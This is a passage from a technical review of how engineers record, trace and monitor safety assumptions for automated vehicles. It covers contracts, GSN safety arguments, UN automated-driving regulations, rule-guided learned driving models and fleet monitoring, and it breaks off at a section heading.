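where ⇒ means "implies". The integrator can then rely on G without examining the inside of the component. Contracts also simplify replacements. A component with the contract (A′, G′) can replace the first one if

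A ⇒ A′ and G′ ⇒ G

The new component works wherever the old one did and guarantees at least as much, so the claims that relied on the old component's guarantee are still supported.

All of this depends on A being complete. Suppose a supplier guarantees that its brakes slow a vehicle at 4 m/s² or more, and states two assumptions: the road is dry and the brake pads are within their wear limit. The supplier tested the brakes on vehicles of up to 2,000 kg. Its customers had always built passenger cars, so nobody wrote the limit down. An integrator now installs the brakes in a shuttle bus that weighs 2,800 kg when full.

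The integrator confirms both stated assumptions and uses 4 m/s² in the formula for the following distance. If the brakes produce just enough force to slow 2,000 kg at 4 m/s², they slow the full shuttle at only about 2.9 m/s². If the shuttle is following at the calculated distance when the vehicle ahead brakes from 20 m/s at the assumed 8 m/s², the shuttle hits it at about 11 m/s, or 40 km/h.

Every link in the integrator's trace is intact. The supplier's report is accurate for the vehicles tested, and A7 is true, since the vehicle ahead braked no harder than assumed. The integrator correctly showed K ⇒ A for the two conditions the supplier had written down, but the guarantee also depended on a third, unwritten one. Braking tests with a full shuttle would have revealed the problem, but integrators buy finished components partly to avoid repeating the supplier's work.

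A contract form with a compulsory field for vehicle mass would help, but only if the form's designer thinks to include it. The integrator could also ask the supplier what range of conditions it tested, and treat every quantity missing from the contract as an open question. MISRA currently has no plans to develop its ideas on such assumptions further.

### The parts of a safety argument

The braking assumption belongs to one branch of a much larger argument. *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, written with engineers from the truck manufacturer MAN and the testing company TÜV SÜD, derives a structure for the whole argument from ten requirements, eight from the literature and two from the team's experience. The examples in this table apply that structure to A7.

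| Part | What developers argue there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The vehicle meets the criteria for acceptable risk | The following distance is long enough if A7 holds |
| Process | The organisation is able to develop a safe vehicle | Engineers review A7 when its source changes |
| Conformity and compliance | The process follows relevant standards and laws | The team used IEEE 2846 to decide which bounds it needs |
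| Context | Outsiders can understand the terms and the system | "Vehicle ahead" includes motorcycles |
| Soundness | There are good reasons to trust the argument | An independent reviewer tried to refute A7 |

The team added context and soundness because of its experience with outside reviewers. Engineers who write an argument can fill its gaps from memory, often without noticing, but an approval authority cannot. Writing down what the engineers know makes some of their hidden assumptions explicit.

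The structure also separates the causal argument from the reasons for believing it. The claim that the gap is long enough if the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² is part of the causal argument. The reasons for choosing 8 m/s² belong to a confidence argument, which developers attach at a marked place called an assurance claim point. An assessor can therefore accept the calculation but reject the 8 m/s² limit it assumes.

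The industry has not agreed on which standards a developer of automated vehicles must follow, so choosing them also involves assumptions. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* therefore calls for linking the requirements in each standard to the development process decisions they led to. If a standard changes, the team can find the affected decisions. Laws need similar links, although few courts have ruled on how those laws apply to automated vehicles.

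The team based the structure on a GSN model from a German research project on automated trucks and planned to publish the details later. It acknowledges that any such structure is partly subjective. Nobody has yet compared this structure with another to see which helps reviewers find more faults.

### Revising the argument at the limits of the ODD

Loba and colleagues report that many people in the car industry still see the safety argument as something to write once development is finished. They cite earlier warnings that developers who collect evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever evidence they have. For example, a team with a thousand successful simulations at 8 m/s² has a motive to argue that 8 m/s² is enough.

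One proposal is to develop the safety argument together with the vehicle, in three phases. In baselining, the team starts with an argument pattern that is not tied to a particular system. During evolution, it fills in the pattern's placeholders, removes parts that do not apply and adds missing ones. In continuous maintenance, after deployment, the team monitors the assumptions and revises the argument when necessary.

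Their case study concerns automated trucks that drive between logistics centres. The ODD includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall. Because a truck on an open road can always meet unexpected snow, the top claim is that it poses no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. The general pattern supports this with two claims:

- The truck correctly determines the conditions around it.
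- It recognises when those conditions are outside the ODD.

Loba and colleagues split the claim about conditions into one claim about road type and another about snowfall, then attach evidence. They also add a claim that recognising an exit from the ODD causes the truck to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a safe stop. Without this claim, a truck could detect heavy snow, recognise that it had left its ODD and drive on, yet still satisfy both original claims. The pattern had relied on the unstated assumption that the truck would react. Other projects that use the pattern could have the same gap, so Loba and colleagues recommend correcting the pattern as well as the argument for this truck.

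After deployment, the operator might find that the trucks fail to detect heavy snowfall more often than the safety argument allows. Developers then look for the cause. They may decide that the original limit was unsuitable and recalibrate it, or they may need to restrict the ODD or install different sensors, and change the argument to match. Recalibration is tempting because it is cheaper, but it is reasonable only if the old limit was stricter than the safety claim needed. Otherwise, it adjusts the argument to fit an inadequate truck.

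According to Loba and colleagues, a deployed vehicle should never have an invalid safety argument. In practice this can only be an aim, because an assumption may become false before anybody notices. The case study is a small constructed example without data from real trucks. It shows how to revise an argument, but not how well a company would manage this with a large fleet and frequent software updates.

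### Searching an argument with OntoGSN

A large safety argument is hard to search by eye, and most tools for drawing GSN diagrams treat the diagrams' statements as plain text. In *OntoGSN*, Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) therefore translated the GSN standard into an OWL ontology with 58 SWRL rules. They went through the standard three times and listed each passage beside the matching part of the ontology, with a reason for the match, so readers can also trace the team's interpretation of the standard.

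Developers who store an argument in this form can query it with SPARQL, a query language for linked data. The following query uses OntoGSN's vocabulary to find all claims that rest on A7 (the lines that define the prefixes are omitted):

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?id ?text WHERE {
    ?a  schema:identifier  "A7" .
    ?x  gsn:inContextOf    ?a .
    { ?goal  gsn:supportedBy*  ?x }       # ?x and everything above it
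    UNION
    { ?x  gsn:supportedBy+  ?goal }       # everything below ?x
    ?goal  a                  gsn:Goal ;
           schema:identifier  ?id ;
           gsn:statement      ?text .
}
```

The query first finds the elements attached to A7, such as a strategy for arguing that the following distance is safe. It then follows the support links up and down and lists every claim it reaches. If A7 is false, the claims above lose part of their support. The claims below may still be true, but the developers argued for them on the assumption that A7 holds, so they also need review.

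If someone marks an assumption as invalid, a rule in OntoGSN also marks the elements in its context as invalid. Marking an assumption as valid does not automatically make those elements valid, which is sensible because one sound assumption does not make a claim sound.

A related rule marks a claim as "not true" when an assumption in its context is not true. This rule is harder to defend, because G12 can hold even when A7 does not, for instance if the automated car brakes much harder than its developers promised. Engineers should therefore read "not true" as "no longer established".

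OntoGSN includes a relation for checking whether assumptions are consistent across argument modules written by different teams or companies. This would suit the brake supplier and the integrator. However, Momcilovic and colleagues do not check the meaning of the statements. A reasoner would find no conflict between "vehicles up to 2,000 kg" in one module and "a full shuttle weighs 2,800 kg" in another unless somebody had also modelled the masses as numbers.

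To evaluate OntoGSN, Momcilovic and colleagues ran a service that scans ontologies for common mistakes and fixed some of the problems it found. They loaded an example argument into a reasoner, which found no contradictions. They also wrote fifteen questions that assurance engineers, domain experts and auditors might ask, and turned them all into queries. One query finds evidence more than 180 days old, which would help with reports like E30. None of the queries finds the claims that rest on an assumption, although the vocabulary clearly allows such a query.

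The group that maintains GSN expressed interest, and other specialists commented on the ontology. The worked example concerns attacks on large language models, and the paper reports no trial in which engineers used OntoGSN to maintain a vehicle's safety case. The evaluation therefore supports the claim that the ontology is consistent and can be used to answer the questions it was built for, but it does not show whether OntoGSN saves engineers work.

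### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs EU type approval of driving systems in fully automated vehicles. According to its recitals, it sets requirements for the manufacturer's safety management, parameters for relevant traffic scenarios, and criteria for assessing whether the manufacturer's safety concept addresses the relevant scenarios, hazards and risks. Loba and colleagues read it as requiring a safety argument for approval.

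On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted global rules for automated driving systems. It voted on identical rules twice, once under each of two international agreements, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
| Parties include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
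| Effect | Binding on the states that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals | Each state decides whether and how to adopt it |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established on 24 June 2026 |

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that they were expected to enter into force in roughly one month, whereas an official quoted by CTV News expected January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) for Regulation No. 185, dated 30 July 2026, gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. The "one month" may refer to the notice, which was issued about five weeks after the vote.

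The Global Technical Regulation has no common starting date. It entered the global registry on the day of the vote, according to *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, explains that each party should then start its own process for adopting some or all of it. A party that decides it cannot do so has to explain why in writing.

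*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Inside Global Tech's legal analysis of the drafts, reports that both sets of rules require a safety case, which an approval authority or another assessor reviews. Regulators also audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. A manufacturer that relies on A7 should therefore expect questions about why harder braking is not reasonably foreseeable.

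Some provisions deal with particular kinds of assumption. An amendment adopted with the Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For T30, a relevant limitation would be that the simulated brakes never overheat.

A guidance document will explain how to apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a draft and several proposed changes from spring 2026:

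- Manufacturers describe how the conditions in the ODD depend on one another. An example would be a lower maximum speed in rain.
- They are encouraged to explain how many people took part in tests of the system, with the calculations and the assumptions behind them.
- They can evaluate test coverage by operating environment, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules, since no single measure is enough.
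- Assessors may use the claims in the safety case to choose their own tests, including tests at or beyond the limits of the ODD.

An assessor could use the last point to examine G12 using a case where the vehicle ahead brakes at 10 m/s². But the guidance explains the rules without adding obligations, and it is not final. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the working party sent a revised version to WP.29 for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027.

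The rules on safety cases may also change, as the UN working group has listed them among the provisions to amend or improve. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* includes a paper Canada submitted in November 2025 on verifying the traceability of safety claims.

### Decay, effort and false confidence

Links become outdated when engineers change one item without updating the others. Software can detect some of these cases, such as a deleted requirement or a test report that is older than the code, but not a change that nobody has entered. For example, if drivers in a city start to brake harder because their new cars have automatic emergency braking, A7 becomes weaker while every item in the trace stays the same.

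Upkeep also takes work, and the person who does it often gains little. An engineer who links D6 to A7 today may save a colleague a week three years from now, but the link doesn't help the engineer finish the current task.

Experiments on ordinary software suggest that the benefit can be substantial. In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?*, Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed (2015) asked 71 participants to perform maintenance tasks on two programs, with links between requirements and code for half of the tasks. With the links, participants worked 24 percent faster on average and produced 50 percent more correct solutions.

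This is much stronger evidence than a worked example by a method's own inventors, but it leaves out important parts of the problem for automated vehicles. Participants received ready-made links, so the experiment did not measure the effort of creating them or keeping them correct for years. The tasks also involved changing code, whereas a safety team has to trace assumptions about traffic through several companies and into a safety argument.

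The most serious objection is that a complete trace can make a weak argument look strong. Suppose the team lowers the bound in A7 to 6 m/s² because passengers complain about the long gaps. It updates the requirement to 32 metres, changes the settings, reruns the tests with the vehicle ahead braking more gently, and attaches the new reports. All the tests pass and every link is up to date, but the car now follows more closely and relies on an assumption that is more likely to be false. A manager who checks only the percentage of requirements with links would see no difference.

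Loba and colleagues cite the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had been influenced by a widespread belief that it was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades. Somebody had to question that belief, because more links between the documents would not have corrected it.

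Reviewers can use a trace to decide where to direct such questions. In the braking example, they would soon find that a claim about fatal collisions depends on a rule of thumb for learner drivers, and could ask for better data before the team runs more simulations. A team that cannot trace everything could start with assumptions like this one, where the source is weak and a mistake could kill someone.

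## Explicit assumptions when driving functions are learned

An engineer tracing the assumed braking of the vehicle ahead eventually reaches a distance controller that reads the value from a settings file. A driving function learned from data may contain no such controller. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes AV2.0, a system from the British company Wayve in which a single neural network trained directly on data performs the whole driving task. Engineers call such a system end-to-end.

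An end-to-end network could make a separate knowledge base pointless, because the network's driving would depend on its training examples and not on the recorded assumptions. Developers might record that pedestrians can step out from between parked cars, and a lawyer might approve the entry, but the car would drive as before. If they raised the assumed braking from 8 to 10 m/s², its following distance would not change. The record would be readable, consistent and well sourced, but it would not describe how the car drives.

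### What stays the same when a network drives

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) argues that much of the difficulty comes from the open world and would remain if engineers programmed every function by hand. Collecting no recordings of hidden pedestrians is the same omission as forgetting about them when writing code. Developers should therefore specify the ODD, the required behaviour and the competencies the vehicle needs before deciding how to build it. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI components, also assumes that they have done this, but gives no method for deriving the network's requirements from the vehicle's.

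Some problems are specific to learned components. Nobody can read the reasons for a decision from a network's parameters, and a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. The safety argument also depends on the labels in the dataset and on how well the data covers the ODD.

This answers half of the objection. Developers need a specification to judge whether a network drives correctly, but having one does not make the network follow it.

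### A pedestrian hidden between parked cars

Nolte and Maurer's engineering model contained a pedestrian stepping out from a row of parked vehicles. Nolte and colleagues take a similar scene and work from the hazard to the training data.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Needs | Obey the traffic code and cause less risk than human drivers in comparable conditions |
| Hazard | Injury to a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian |
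| Hazardous behaviour | The car follows its lane too fast to brake in time |
| Safety goal | Prevent collisions with vulnerable road users |
| Specification insufficiency | Nobody specified occluded areas that can contain pedestrians |
| Triggering condition | A pedestrian is in such an area |
| Required competency | Respond to occluded vulnerable road users |
| Data requirement | The training data must contain labelled occluded areas |

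The ODD in the example included pedestrians and parked vehicles, but the specification left out the hidden space between the vehicles. Everything down to the required competency applies to any automated vehicle, but the data requirement applies only if a neural network handles perception and decisions.

The case is hypothetical. Nolte and colleagues assembled it largely from earlier publications and did not train a network. They acknowledge that no existing approach fully connects behaviour specifications to the needs of AI development.

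The data requirement is also the weakest step. Suppose a team labels ten thousand gaps between parked cars, all in recordings of drivers who pass them at 50 km/h. The dataset meets the requirement, but a network that imitates those drivers will pass the gaps at 50 km/h too. The labels affect an end-to-end network only if training uses them, for instance by making the network predict occluded areas as well as a path. Developers would also need a requirement for how the recorded drivers behave and a test of whether the trained car slows down.

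### Assumptions in data and rewards

Learned systems have fewer special cases that can hide assumptions, but their developers make many choices about data and training. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) describe theirs in unusual detail in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*. Their vision-language-action model takes camera images and text and produces driving commands with a written explanation. They first trained it to imitate an automated driver in CARLA, a driving simulator, using about 20,000 images, and then refined it with a reward based on the UK Highway Code.

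| Place | Choice | Assumption it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Label set | A second AI model describes each image with a fixed list of true-or-false statements | The list includes everything the rules need, and the second model fills it in correctly |
| Data selection | The examples come from an automated driver that reacts to red lights and obstacles ahead | This driver is worth imitating |
| Filter | Software removes repeated images of the car standing still | Long waits have little to teach |
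| Reward | Every applicable rule counts equally | Failing to yield to a pedestrian is as bad as driving slightly too fast |
| Threshold | Only the largest of several factors lengthens the following distance | Rain and poor visibility together need no more distance than the worse of the two |

The assumption about the automated driver proved false. After imitation alone, the model failed the yielding check in every case and met the speed rule on icy roads only 43.6 percent of the time. Dagda and colleagues explain that the demonstrations did not always obey the rules. The label set may also have contributed. The team describes collecting data in clear and rainy weather, so the second model may have misclassified some wet roads as icy.

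Developers can record all five choices the same way as the braking assumption. If someone shows that rain and fog together require longer gaps, the team can find the threshold, the reward that uses it and every model trained with that reward.

Developers cannot record what the network learned from the data. If nearly all pedestrians in the training images cross at marked crossings, the network may brake in response to the markings more than to the people. Nobody chose that assumption, and it is not stated in the code or the dataset. Developers can suspect it from the data, but they have to test the network to find out.

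### Four ways to connect rules to a learned driver

| Method | What developers can trace | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirements | From a rule to the examples collected for it | What the network learns from the examples |
| Training signals | From a rule to a term in the reward and a training run | Whether the behaviour carries over to new situations |
| A rule-based planner or checker beside the network | From a rule to a particular decision that it changed | Whether the planner's or checker's own inputs and assumptions are right |
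| Behaviour tests | From a rule to scenarios, pass criteria and results | What happens in situations nobody tested |

Tests address the objection most directly because they do not require anyone to understand the network. In the hidden pedestrian example, testers could simulate the same street with and without the parked cars. If the car passes at the same speed both times, it is not responding to the occluded areas, even if the training data contained many of them. The testers would still need the specification to know how much the car should slow down.

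The methods also differ in how quickly a mistake can be corrected. Developers can edit a rule in a checker in minutes, though they then have to retest it. Changing a data requirement or reward has no effect until they retrain the network, and retraining may alter behaviour that was previously correct.

### Rules as a training signal

In the second stage of training, Dagda and colleagues' model proposes four actions for each image. A simple model of vehicle motion projects each action a short time ahead, and a program checks the result against three rules, which cover suitable speed, following distance and yielding to vulnerable road users. An action scores +1 for each rule it satisfies and −1 for each rule it breaks. Rules that do not apply do not count. The reward is the average score plus a small bonus for satisfied rules, minus a penalty for departing from the automated driver's action.

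The team tested the model on about 3,600 other images. The scores for individual rules run from −1 (always broken) to +1 (always satisfied).

| Measure | After imitation | After the best rule-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rule checks passed | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Suitable speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Yielding | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The change in yielding is striking, but the check only tests whether the car starts to slow down. A car that braked gently and still hit the pedestrian would pass. The same checks supplied both the reward and the test score, so the experiment shows that the model learned to satisfy the checks, but not how well the checks represent the Highway Code. If the second AI model overlooked a pedestrian, neither the reward nor the score would reveal it.

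The tests used recorded data, so the model's actions never affected its later inputs. On straight roads, the best version braked in 38.7 percent of its decisions, compared with about 30 percent for two versions trained with other algorithms. Only a test in moving traffic could show whether this braking is sensible caution or repeated, needless slowing.

Dagda and colleagues also retrained the best version, leaving one rule out of the reward each time. Without the yielding rule, violations of that rule rose from zero to 6.1 percent. They conclude that each rule mainly affects the behaviour it describes. But yielding violations also rose to 5.4 percent when they removed the speed rule and to 4.4 percent when they removed the following-distance rule. A rule can therefore be traced clearly to its term in the reward, but much less clearly from there to the car's behaviour.

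### Rules beside the network

A rule-based planner can also run alongside a learned one and have more influence where the learned one has less experience. Patrikar, Veer and colleagues (2024), in *RuleFuser*, give both planners the same set of possible paths. The rule-based planner scores the paths against seven ranked rules, with avoiding collisions first, and distributes a fixed number of points among them. The network adds points of its own, and has more to give when the scene resembles its training data. For each path,

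β_post = β_prior + n

where β_prior is the number of points from the rules, n is the number from the network, and β_post is the total. The car takes the path with the highest total.

Suppose the rules give 80 points to slowing down and 20 to keeping speed, and the network splits its points nine to one in favour of keeping speed. In a familiar scene the network might have 500 points, so keeping speed wins by 470 to 130. In an unfamiliar scene it might have only 30, so slowing down wins by 83 to 47.

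Patrikar and colleagues used recorded drives from Boston and Singapore to train the network in one city and test it in both. Their safety score combines collisions and leaving the road, and lower values are better.

| Trained in | Tested in | Learned planner | Rule-based planner | RuleFuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Boston | Singapore | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
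| Singapore | Singapore | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Singapore | Boston | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

RuleFuser improved on the learned planner's score by 58 percent when Singapore was the unfamiliar city and by 19 percent when Boston was, or 38 percent on average. The rule-based planner alone achieved nearly all of the gain in Singapore, but in Boston neither planner did well alone and the combination was clearly better.

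The rule-based planner's weakness in Boston came from its assumption that other road users would keep their current velocity, which is also the FZI driving software's default for pedestrians. In one case, the planner did not move the car forward fast enough, and the vehicle behind would have hit it. Patrikar and colleagues had expected the rules to prevent more collisions than the network, and they found the cause when they investigated the result. They could find it because the prediction was a separate, known part of the planner.

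RuleFuser's method of shifting weight to the rules also depends on the assumption that the network can tell when a scene is unfamiliar. The network trained in Singapore had only about a fifth fewer points to give in Boston than in Singapore, although traffic in Boston drives on the other side of the road. The tests covered three seconds at a time against recorded traffic that could not react to the car. The learned planner also received a map and the positions of other road users, so it was not the kind of end-to-end network meant in the objection. Patrikar and colleagues leave end-to-end networks to future work.

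*SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses rules to check a decision after a model has made it. A multimodal language model, which can process video as well as text, first suggests an action such as "slow to a stop". Detectors identify traffic lights and signs. A Markov logic network, a set of weighted logical formulas, then calculates the most probable action from these detections and the model's suggestion. If the result contradicts the suggestion, the program corrects the action and the model continues from the corrected action.

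The formulas come from the California Driver Handbook. The researchers measured how often the chosen actions broke them on two datasets.

| Version | BDD-X | DriveLM |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.64% | 1.03% |
| With improved training and examples of similar drives | 5.90% | 1.03% |
| With the rule check as well | 4.50% | 0.75% |

On BDD-X, most of the improvement came before the rule check. The check prevented roughly 30 violations in 2,123 test cases, and about two in 685 on DriveLM. It does not prevent every violation because other evidence, including the language model's suggestion, can outweigh a formula with a low weight. The weights come from recorded and simulated driving.

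The explicit vocabulary also helped the system find relevant past drives, even before it applied any rules. When the system searched for similar drives using only video and control signals, it chose the right type of action about 60 percent of the time, no better than the base model. Adding facts such as "there is a stop sign" to the search raised this to 91 percent.

Zhang and colleagues found that the check barely affected the accuracy of the predicted speed and direction. It made too few corrections to change the average much, but the result leaves open whether a car told to "stop" then produces commands that stop it.

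The detector and the handbook both introduce assumptions about where the car drives. The detector learned traffic lights and signs from about 23 minutes of driving in San Diego. DriveLM builds on nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, where California's handbook does not apply. Applying California's rules to this data is the same kind of mistake as using a Belgian speed-limit rule in Austria, but a reader can find this one because the source of the formulas is known.

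### Better driving and traceable decisions

These results all concern behaviour. None of the three teams measured whether engineers could find a faulty assumption faster or whether an assessor could trace a safety claim to its source, and better driving does not establish either. A network trained with a reward can learn to yield without recording why it yielded on a particular street. A logged rule could help investigators after a crash even if it had never improved the driving.

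*Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) provides some evidence on both questions. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the car manufacturer Xiaomi EV turned the output of a perception system into facts in an OWL ontology. A reasoner applies 177 SWRL rules to these facts and derives risks, each with its source, the road user in danger and the rule used to derive it. A vision-language model receives this information along with the camera images and guides a planner.

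In one scene, a pedestrian is hidden from the car and another vehicle brakes suddenly. The reasoner finds no visible reason for the braking and applies a rule that something unseen may be crossing in front of that vehicle. The system then brakes hard. A comparison system that searches the same rules by keyword finds rules about visible pedestrians, including one about a pedestrian lying in the road, and brakes gently.

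An engineer reviewing this decision can trace the hard braking back to the inferred risk, the rule and the observed facts. The step from risk to braking is less certain. The record shows that the model received the rule, but the model might have braked hard because of the images alone. Rerunning the scene without the rule would help settle this. Liu and colleagues did so across their whole test set of 387 scenes, comparing several kinds of input.

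| Information given to the model | Score for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault | Overall planning score |
|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 86.22 | 61.55 |
| Best keyword search | 87.53 | 62.88 |
| Inferred risks only | 89.24 | 63.22 |
| Inferred risks and descriptions of the rules | 90.29 | 64.18 |

The information therefore has a modest average effect on the driving, and the rule descriptions add to the effect of the conclusions. But an average effect does not establish the cause of a single decision. Liu and colleagues also point out that the reasoner can infer only risks its rules cover, and that missed or noisy observations can change its conclusions. Only 39 of the 177 rules identify a risk, so a result of "no risk" may mean that no rule covers the danger.

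### Safety cases for learned drivers

A safety argument for a learned driver needs a place to state such limits. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) offer two argument patterns in GSN for vehicles that take instructions in ordinary language. One is for arguing that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions, such as reversing towards a pedestrian, and the other that it accepts safe ones. They apply both patterns to SimLingo, a vision-language-action model.

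The top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, comes with several stated conditions:

- SimLingo runs in the CARLA simulator.
- It operates in a closed loop, so its actions affect what it sees next.
- Other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly.
- Its sensor is a camera.

The approach also requires someone to label instructions as safe or dangerous in context. "Overtake" may be safe on an empty road but dangerous before a bend, so the label depends on a judgement about the scene that could be wrong.

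Yu and colleagues record the simulated pedestrians' random behaviour as context. It would fit better as an assumption, because the test results depend on it and reviewers should be able to dispute it. Real pedestrians wait for gaps, follow one another and run for buses. A simulation with random movements may rarely produce a child who runs out from between two parked cars just as the vehicle arrives. The patterns make this condition easy to find, but support for traceability is still future work, so a team that changed the condition would have to search for the affected claims and tests by hand.

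For a commercial end-to-end system, Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and Wayve, published part of an assurance case for AV2.0. It lists explicit documents that developers keep although a single network does the driving:

- high-level requirements that define the ODD and the vehicle's behaviour
- refined and prioritised requirements, which reviewers check against standards
- a scoring report on how well the dataset suits the ODD
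- a traceability matrix, change logs and a version history for the requirements

This is close to what Nolte and colleagues recommend, and it suggests that end-to-end developers can keep explicit specifications. It also takes a lot of work, because following the full structure would produce at least 150 smaller cases. Chen and colleagues therefore collect the entries in spreadsheets and plan to generate the diagrams automatically.

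These documents govern development, and the car does not consult them while driving. Much of the evidence consists of reports that a document exists and has passed review. In the example of the row of parked cars, an assessor could check that the behaviour definition mentions hidden pedestrians and that the dataset contains them, but would still need test results to know whether the car slows down.

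## Checking assumptions after deployment

Test results describe a vehicle and its surroundings as they were before deployment. Other drivers may later brake harder, or a software update may change how the vehicle predicts their movements. Developers are more likely to notice such changes if they turn the safety argument's recorded assumptions into monitors, which check those assumptions against data from the road.

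### From a recorded assumption to a monitor

Assumption A7 is that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². A single harder stop would make it false, and some drivers will brake harder, so it needs rewording before anyone can usefully monitor it. The team has to decide how many exceptions there can be before its safety argument fails. Suppose the argument still holds with one braking event above the limit per 100,000 hours of following traffic. This rate and the other details in the table are illustrative.

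| Step | Decision for A7 |
|---|---|
| Name the observable quantity | Deceleration of the vehicle directly ahead, averaged over 0.3 seconds |
| Set a threshold | More than 8 m/s² counts as an event; the fleet may have one event per 100,000 hours |
| Collect data | Each car counts its hours behind other vehicles and uploads a recording of every event |
| Decide who acts | An engineer checks each recording within two days; a safety board reviews the rate monthly and can restrict the fleet |
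| Revise the claim | If the rate is too high, the team changes A7 and reviews everything linked to it |

An engineer needs to check the monitor's reports because a noisy radar signal can look like hard braking. A board needs the authority to restrict the fleet, or nobody will have to act on those reports.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to include safety performance indicators (SPIs) in the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured value with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developers have to correct the argument.

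By this definition, many useful measurements are not SPIs. Smooth cornering matters to passengers, but the safety case may not depend on it. Even a safety-related measurement needs a threshold that suits the particular vehicle. A camera that misses 1 percent of objects may be good enough in a car with several other sensors but unacceptable in a car without them.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) describes how UL 4600 uses SPIs. The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, which count past harm or incidents, from leading indicators, which give warning beforehand. It does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. For A7, rear-end collisions would be a lagging indicator and hard braking by vehicles ahead a leading one, since most hard stops end without a collision.

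UL 4600 also requires developers to record the vehicle configuration for each measurement and to reconsider the SPIs when they update the software. Otherwise, a team could add up hours from two software versions as if the same system had driven all of them.

An SPI that stays within its threshold does not prove the claim. For example, the claim that the car does not run into a braking vehicle ahead can fail because the car's own brakes are worn, even while the indicator for A7 stays within its threshold. Ratiu and colleagues add that a safety case is usually too large for developers to attach an SPI to every claim.

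### Seconds in the vehicle, months in the fleet

When the vehicle ahead brakes at 9 m/s², the car behind has to respond within a fraction of a second. A monitor in the following car can detect the hard stop and trigger the strongest braking available. This doesn't require data on how common such stops are.

The fleet count takes weeks or months, so it cannot help the car in danger, but it can show that the assumed limit is wrong. Koopman and Kane point out that some SPI violations are visible only across a fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the one allowed or part of a worrying trend, and data from the car involved is not enough to determine which.

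The two kinds of monitor should share data. If a car handles every hard stop well and deletes the recordings, its developers will never learn that A7 is failing.

### How much driving is enough

Suppose the fleet has recorded no braking above 8 m/s². If such events happen independently and at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(no events) = e^(−λT)

The highest rate the argument allows is λ = 1/100,000 per hour. At that rate, the probability of no event in 300,000 hours is e⁻³, or about 5 percent. If a fleet operates for 300,000 hours without an event, the developer can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is within the limit. This is an instance of the rule of three, which gives an upper 95 percent bound on the rate of about 3/T after T hours without an event.

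A thousand cars that each follow traffic for five hours a day would accumulate 300,000 hours in 60 days. Ten test cars would need more than 16 years at the same rate, so a developer usually cannot settle a question that requires this much driving until after deployment.

A single event does not refute the claim, because a fleet exactly at the limit would average three in 300,000 hours.

| Events in 300,000 hours | Conclusion at 95 percent confidence |
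|---|---|
| 0 | The rate is within the limit |
| 1 to 6 | Undecided |
| 7 or more | The rate is above the limit |

The team would need about 474,000 hours in total to support the claim if one event occurs, and about 630,000 if two occur. The team should decide in advance what the fleet will do while the result is inconclusive.

The calculation has its own assumptions, which belong in the record. It assumes that events are independent, which is false if ten cars from the fleet record hard stops caused by the same pile-up. It assumes that the rate stays the same across places, seasons and years, although the rate could rise as more drivers buy cars with automatic emergency braking. It also assumes that the monitor detects every event. If the monitor detects only half of them, the fleet needs 600,000 hours.

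In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) object to using one overall failure rate for machine-learning components, because their performance depends strongly on conditions such as rain. They divide the ODD into situations and keep separate evidence for each. The same objection applies to braking. If only 3 percent of the 300,000 hours were in heavy rain, the fleet has 9,000 hours of evidence about it. If no event occurred in those hours, they show only that the event rate in heavy rain is below about one per 3,000 hours, which is 33 times the allowed rate.

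### Deriving monitors from challenges

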